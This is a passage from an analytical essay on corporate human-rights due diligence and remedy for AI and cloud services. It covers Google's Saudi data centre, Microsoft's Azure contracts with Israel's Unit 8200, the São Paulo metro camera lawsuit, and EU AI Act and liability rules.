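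The campaign then moved to Alphabet's shareholders. The advocacy group SumOfUs filed a proposal for a public report on data centres in countries with serious human rights problems. In Alphabet's *2022 Proxy Statement*, the board opposed the proposal and confirmed that the Saudi assessment existed. It pointed to Google's human rights website, transparency reports and a blog post on cloud regions, and argued that another report would give shareholders no useful information.

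The proposal failed in June 2022 with 17.31% of the vote, according to PRI's *Human Rights Assessment of Data Center Siting at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*, an entry in a database for investors. Access Now's *Google’s plans in Saudi Arabia* puts support among independent shareholders at 57.6%, by Access Now's own calculation. Both figures can be right because some Alphabet shares carry more votes than others, and executives, officers and a former chief executive held enough of the shares with more votes to outvote everyone else. Access Now's figure suggests that many outside investors did not find the existing disclosures sufficient.

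Shareholders voted on the subject again a year later. Alphabet's *2023 Annual Meeting of Stockholders* (2023) records 1.67 billion votes for and 11.07 billion against, about 13% in favour. On 15 November 2023, Google Cloud (2023) announced the opening of the region in Dammam.

Google may well have changed the project because of the assessment. It might have kept certain kinds of data out of the country or restricted what local staff could see, or it might have made only a few trivial changes. In either case, an outsider would have seen a statement that an assessment existed, followed by an opening ceremony.

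There are good reasons to withhold the full assessment on Saudi Arabia, but they don't justify withholding everything. A full report could identify people who spoke to the assessors, and it could show the government where Google's security was weak. Companies also get franker advice when it is confidential. But Access Now had asked for a summary of the findings and the steps taken, and the shareholder proposal expressly allowed Alphabet to leave out confidential information.

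### Microsoft and the Israeli military

Microsoft's case ended differently, largely because journalists obtained inside evidence. In May 2025 the company said it had found no evidence that anyone had used its Azure cloud or AI technologies to harm people in Gaza. In August the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was using Azure to store and process vast numbers of intercepted Palestinian phone calls. Microsoft hired a law firm to investigate, and on 25 September it disabled some of the unit's services. Access Now, Amnesty and other groups wrote to the company at about the same time and published the letter in October, according to Human Rights Watch's *Microsoft Should Avoid Contributing to Rights Abuses* (2025).

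They were not satisfied with the reply, or rather with the lack of one. A second letter followed on 7 May 2026, a date given by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, or EFF, a US digital rights group that signed it. Access Now's *Joint letter to Microsoft regarding Israeli military use of Azure cloud* also carries the names of Amnesty International, Fight for the Future and the Palestinian group 7amleh. Drawing on press investigations and leaked documents, the signatories alleged that:

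- Unit 8200 had stored more than 11,500 terabytes of data on Azure by July 2025, and unnamed sources in the unit said the military used it to choose bombing targets.
- The military's monthly use of Azure's AI tools rose 64-fold between September 2023 and March 2024, mostly through translation and a large language model.
- Microsoft provided intelligence units with about 19,000 hours of engineering support during the war.

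From this, the signatories concluded that Microsoft's help had "played a substantial role" in the assault on Gaza, and that the company and its staff might be liable for complicity in international crimes. The usage figures are evidence of how much the military relied on Microsoft, but they can't show which strikes depended on its software, and the signatories acknowledged that they didn't know the full extent of the services. Their main demand was that Microsoft publish the law firm's findings in full. They also asked which services remained active, whether the company had consulted affected people, and how it would provide a remedy to Palestinians.

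Microsoft announced the end of the inquiry on 4 June. Davies and Abraham (2026), in *Microsoft announces it will expand human rights governance and accountability measures*, report, quoting its summary, that the "factual findings remain the same". The company promised stricter reviews before it signs national security contracts, repeated checks in conflict zones, closer oversight of staff who hold foreign security clearances, and an anonymous channel for employees' concerns. These measures address the groups' questions about due diligence fairly well, but they apply to future contracts and include nothing for people already harmed.

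Managers also faced consequences. The Institute for Human Rights and Business's *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* (2026) reports that Microsoft removed many senior executives of its Israeli operations and made the office report to France instead of Dubai. EFF complained that the public had to infer that the country manager's reported dismissal was connected to the investigation.

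An inquiry that a company pays for and mostly keeps private can change its conduct. Microsoft cut off a military customer and later reorganised a subsidiary. But it had earlier concluded that there was no evidence of harm, with little effect, and it acted only after reporters published details it could not easily dismiss. Google and Amazon had not substantively answered similar letters by October 2025, according to EFF. Outside evidence seems to have mattered more than the existence of a review, which is a good argument for giving regulators and affected people access to the findings before a scandal.

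### What the law requires

Article 27 of the EU AI Act comes closest to the mandatory assessment that Access Now wanted. It applies only to some organisations that use high-risk systems: public bodies, private providers of public services, and firms that use AI to judge people's creditworthiness or price life and health insurance.

Before first using the system, the organisation must describe how it will use it, for how long and how often. It must also identify which groups the system may affect and what harm they could suffer. The organisation must set out how people will oversee the system and what it will do if the harm occurs, including how anyone can complain. It must send the results to a regulator and update them when circumstances change. The EU planned to apply these duties from 2 August 2026, but amendments that year postponed them to 2 December 2027.

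A welfare ministry that uses software to flag claims for fraud will therefore have to do an assessment. A private employer that uses it to rank job applicants generally won't, even though the Act treats hiring as high-risk. A power grid operator won't either, because Article 27 leaves out critical infrastructure, the example that showed the gap in data protection assessments.

The companies that make high-risk systems must separately identify and manage risks to fundamental rights, a requirement Nonnecke and Dawson recommended when the Act was a draft. But in most cases these companies can check their own compliance. Public authorities must put a summary of their Article 27 findings in an EU database, which has a non-public section for police and migration uses, while a bank has to report only to the regulator. Article 27 also has no rule like the Toronto Declaration's, under which a company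 should abandon a system if its risks are too high.

It would not have settled either dispute. A cloud region is not in itself a high-risk AI system, and the Act excludes military uses.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states separate from the EU, opened a broader treaty for signature in September 2024, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence. States that ratify it must assess and reduce the risks of AI to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and keep doing so as systems change. They must also consider whether some uses need a moratorium or a ban, so the convention accommodates both of Access Now's positions.

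The convention covers public authorities and companies that act for them. For other companies, each state can choose between applying the convention's obligations and taking other measures, so two governments can ratify it and impose quite different duties on the same developer. Israel and the United States both signed on the first day, but signing does not yet bind them. Even ratification would probably not oblige Israel to assess what Unit 8200 does with Azure, because the convention excludes national defence and lets states exempt activities that protect their national security.

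## What people harmed by automated decisions are owed

Companies and governments assess systems to prevent harm, but some harm will happen anyway. *Forgotten Pillar* (Micek and Landale, 2013) sets out what a company should do when it does. Micek and Landale wrote for telecoms companies, which governments were pressing to help spy on dissidents and cut off protesters. Their plan does not deal with AI, but they suggested that the guidance could inform the whole information and communication technology industry.

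### Ten steps for telecoms companies

Following the UN Guiding Principles, Micek and Landale divide remedy into procedure, which is how a person complains and gets an answer, and substance, which is what the person receives at the end, such as an explanation, an apology or money. A company that runs an efficient hotline but never changes anything in response to complaints provides only the procedural part.

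Three of the ten steps are procedural. Before entering a country or launching a service, a company should check whether people there could get redress, and reconsider if they could not. It should open a complaint channel that people know about and can use safely, if necessary in a nearby country with stronger protections. It should also answer complaints quickly and allow appeals.

The other seven steps are forms of redress, roughly in order of how much they burden the company. They run from stopping the harmful activity, through apologies and outside investigations, to compensation. Few cases need all seven, and Micek and Landale thought an explanation and measures to prevent a repetition would often be enough.

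Micek and Landale's most useful idea for AI is that companies should include remedy in due diligence from the start. A company that waits for the first complaint may have kept no evidence and be unable to identify the people it harmed. They argued mainly that settling early costs less than boycotts, lawsuits and lost executive time. They admitted that nobody had measured this in telecoms and relied on reports from other industries. The argument is also weaker when victims don't know who harmed them, because the company's cheapest option is then to say nothing.

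Their case study was TeliaSonera, a telecoms company based in Sweden with 170 million subscribers. In 2012 Swedish journalists reported that the company had given security services in several former Soviet countries direct access to its network. The services could read messages and locate phones, and they had arrested members of the opposition.

TeliaSonera reviewed the interception rules, moved decisions about government requests to more senior managers, and brought in a law firm and the Danish Institute for Human Rights as outside reviewers. Its chief executive resigned after the law firm criticised the checks the company had made before entering Uzbekistan. Micek and Landale gave the company credit for its reforms but could not tell whether any of them had helped the people under surveillance. They told TeliaSonera to contact the victims who had come forward, work out with them what would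 put things right, and pay compensation where necessary. Thirteen years later, it is also unclear whether Microsoft's reforms after the inquiry into Unit 8200 have helped the people under surveillance.

### What AI makes harder

Much of the plan applies to AI. A job applicant needs a complaint channel she has heard of and trusts, just as a phone subscriber does. Micek and Landale also warned against "disposals", in which a company sells a controversial subsidiary and leaves the people harmed with no obvious place to complain. An AI company that quietly withdraws a biased product does something similar, unless it also reopens the decisions its customers made with that product.

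The Toronto Declaration, which Access Now published with Amnesty five years after the plan, covers remedy in paragraphs 52 to 56. It recognises that people may not know how an opaque system reached a decision about them, or whether it discriminated. Sometimes the ministry or company can't explain the decision either. The problem is worst in the courts, because a judge who relies on such software is also the person who should provide the remedy.

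The drafters wanted companies to make named roles responsible for redress, subject to appeal and judicial review. They wanted states to make clear who is legally responsible for decisions made with machine learning, and to provide victims with reparation, which can include compensation, sanctions against those responsible and guarantees that the harm won't be repeated. Under paragraph 17, a way to get redress must exist before anyone deploys the system, which is close to Micek and Landale's first step.

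A rejected applicant may never learn that a machine ranked her, whereas a government shutdown of the phone network is obvious to the people it affects. Victims of secret phone surveillance can also be unaware of it, which is why TeliaSonera's victims needed journalists to uncover it. Amnesty International's *Algorithmic Accountability Toolkit*, a guide to investigating government systems, notes that many of the best-known investigations, including those in Rotterdam, France and Denmark, relied on years of research.

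An applicant who does find out must still prove that the software harmed her. In the earlier hiring example, the software passed 200 of 1,000 men and 100 of 1,000 women to interview. Suppose a court finds the difference unjustified and decides that women should have been interviewed at the same rate as men. Women then lost 100 interviews because of the software, but nobody can say which of the 900 rejected women would have got them. If nothing else distinguishes these women, the chance that any one of them lost an interview is 100 in 900, or about 11%. A court that requires each woman to show that she probably lost an interview would dismiss all 900 claims.

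Damages for the whole group would avoid this problem. The employer could also correct the software and run the applications again, if it had kept them. But it may have filled the jobs by then, so some of the women would still need compensation. TeliaSonera had no equivalent remedy, because a security service would still know what it had read in a text message.

Decisions made with AI also tend to involve more companies. One firm may train the model, another may build the hiring product, and the employer may choose the cut-off score. Unless the law makes one of them answerable to the applicant, she may have to work out which one caused the problem before she can sue.

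### Cameras in the São Paulo metro

In 2018 the Brazilian consumer institute Idec sued ViaQuatro, a private company that runs Line 4 of the São Paulo metro. ViaQuatro had installed advertising screens with cameras in seven stations. Software from another company, AdMobilize, estimated the age, gender and emotions of people who looked at the adverts.

The judgment of the Tribunal de Justiça do Estado de São Paulo records that Idec wanted an end to the filming, compensation for passengers, and at least R$100 million in collective damages. Early in the case, the court ordered ViaQuatro to switch off the cameras within 48 hours or pay R$50,000 a day. It then told the company to cover the cameras with stickers.

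ViaQuatro replied that its system detected faces without recognising anyone, deleted individual data immediately and kept only anonymous statistics, according to IRIS's *Public Civil Action IDEC vs. ViaQuatro* (2019). Access Now filed an expert opinion against the company on 23 June 2020, as it reported in *Data for sale in Brazil* (2020). The opinion, *Brazil Expert Opinion Facial Categorization*, argued that detection means only finding a face in an image, and that software that also sorts faces by age and gender processes biometric data, even if it doesn't identify anyone by name. Access Now also argued that there is no sound scientific basis for inferring emotions from facial expressions, and that sorting everyone into male and female discriminates against trans and non-binary people.

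Judge Patrícia Martins Conceição ruled mostly for Idec on 7 May 2021. She held that ViaQuatro had to prove its claims about the system, and noted that it had never requested an expert examination of the equipment in this case. The company had instead offered a report from an earlier suit, which three individuals had brought against it and lost. She rejected the report because Idec had no part in producing it, and added that the expert had tested identical equipment, not the machines in the stations. She found that ViaQuatro had in any case filmed people for commercial purposes without telling them, which violated consumer law and their right to control their own image.

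The ruling allows ViaQuatro to restart the cameras if it gets passengers' consent first, so Access Now's *Privacy win for 350,000 people in São Paulo* overstates it as "banning facial recognition technology" in the metro. The article also overstates the link between the judge's criticism of ViaQuatro and Access Now's expert opinion, since the judgment does not name Access Now. The judge relied on consent, data protection and consumer law, so the case is not a precedent on discrimination.

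The judge awarded R$100,000 (about $19,000), a thousandth of what Idec had asked for. She called Idec's figure extremely excessive because nobody had shown that ViaQuatro permanently stored, shared or published the images, and because such a large payment might affect the service or fares. She refused separate compensation for passengers because Idec had not provided evidence for calculating it.

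Both sides appealed, according to Columbia Global Freedom of Expression's *O caso das câmeras de reconhecimento facial no Metrô de São Paulo* (2022). Idec (2023) reported that the appeal court raised the award to R$500,000 on 10 May 2023 and that ViaQuatro could still appeal. The larger award would have been R$1.43 for each of the 350,000 people in Access Now's headline, but neither award gave the people filmed anything because the money was to go to a public fund for collective rights.

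ViaQuatro was not following the 2013 plan, but the plan's ten steps show which parts of a remedy the case produced:

| Step | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1. Consider remedy before launch | ViaQuatro did not tell passengers about the filming, so they could not object |
| 2. Open a complaint channel | The trial judgment mentions none |
| 3. Respond quickly | The case took about three years to reach judgment and two more on appeal |
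| 4. Stop the harmful activity | ViaQuatro switched off the cameras under a court order |
| 5. Review staff conduct and policy | The court made prior consent a condition of any restart |
| 6. Preserve evidence | ViaQuatro said its system deleted individual data immediately |
| 7. Acknowledge and apologise | ViaQuatro defended the system as lawful, and the trial court ordered no apology |
| 8. Accept independent investigation | ViaQuatro did not request an examination of the actual equipment |
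| 9. Work with the rest of the industry | The order bound only ViaQuatro |
| 10. Compensate those affected | The courts awarded R$500,000 to a public fund and nothing to individuals |

Preserving evidence can conflict with protecting privacy. If ViaQuatro did delete every image, it limited the harm but made it almost impossible for any passenger to prove that the cameras had filmed her. A company in that position should preserve the software, its settings and its test results instead of images of people's faces.

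The guarantee against repetition was also narrow. Metrô-SP, the state company that runs other lines, planned its own facial recognition system. Public defenders and civil society groups sued, and a judge suspended the project in March 2022, but the appeal court let it go ahead, according to the law firm BMA. The judge in Idec's case had distinguished security cameras, which she considered acceptable and even necessary, from advertising.

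### Complaint channels, courts and regulators

When Access Now announced the plan in 2013, it gave courts primary responsibility for remedy. Company channels were to support the courts by collecting evidence and settling disputes early.

The UN commentary in Shift's *Pillar 3* makes the best case for company complaint channels. They can be quick and cheap, work across borders, and handle complaints that don't amount to a human rights violation. If a bank's software wrongly freezes someone's account, an employee might restore it that afternoon, while a court could take months. Complaints can also reveal a pattern, such as most coming from customers with foreign names.

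People have to know about the complaints channel, trust it and be able to use it. The commentary also says that a company can't legitimately be the sole judge of a complaint against it. It should seek an agreed solution or send the dispute to an independent body, and it must not use the channel to keep people out of court.

A court can order a company to stop and make it prove what its software does, as the São Paulo court did. But lawsuits are expensive, and the Guiding Principles list the lack of collective actions as a barrier to justice. The three individuals who sued ViaQuatro by themselves lost, while Idec won with support from public defenders and prosecutors. This suggests that people do better when they can pool their resources, although the comparison is imperfect because the judge in Idec's case excluded the expert report from the earlier suit.

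Regulators are best placed to find harm that its victims can't see. A regulator with the right powers could demand the results for all 2,000 job applicants without waiting for a complaint. But fines usually go to the state, so the rejected women might get no more than São Paulo's passengers did.

A company channel is the sensible place to start with an obvious individual error, provided the person can still go to court. But it is close to useless for hidden discrimination until a regulator or journalist has uncovered the problem, so AI calls for a larger role for regulators than Micek and Landale gave them.

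### What claimants can use in late 2026

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation uses a high-risk system to help make a decision that seriously affects them. They can ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. According to Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*, the right applies even if a human made the final decision, and the request goes to the organisation that used the software, not its maker. The right covers private employers, unlike the Act's duty to assess fundamental rights. It does not entitle anyone to a new decision or to money.

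It is unclear whether people can use this right yet. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that the amendments postponing the Act's assessment duties took effect on 27 July. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* says the new dates apply to Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so read literally, it has applied since the original date of 2 August. An employer could argue that no system is legally high-risk until the section defining that category applies. Even if the applicant won that argument, the software's maker would not yet have to give the employer the information needed for a good explanation.

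Data protection law is more useful for now. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions that software makes alone if they have legal or similarly serious effects, and generally lets people ask for human review. In 2023 the EU Court of Justice ruled, in a case about the German credit agency Schufa, that a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. In February 2025 it ruled that an Austrian customer who had been refused a €10-a-month phone contract was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the company had actually used the data. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the material to a court or regulator, which decides how much to disclose. People can also claim compensation for distress or financial loss, but they have to prove the harm.

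The European Commission proposed an AI liability directive in September 2022 to make claims easier to prove. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had caused the software's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. The disclosure rule could have given the 900 women the figures, but even with the presumption, each would have had to show that the output kept her from getting an interview.

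A revised product liability directive covers software placed on the EU market after 9 December 2026 and makes some defects easier to prove. People can claim compensation under it for death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for discrimination alone. A rejected job applicant would do better with EU equality law. The employer must disprove discrimination once she produces facts that suggest it, such as interview rates, but only the employer holds those rates.
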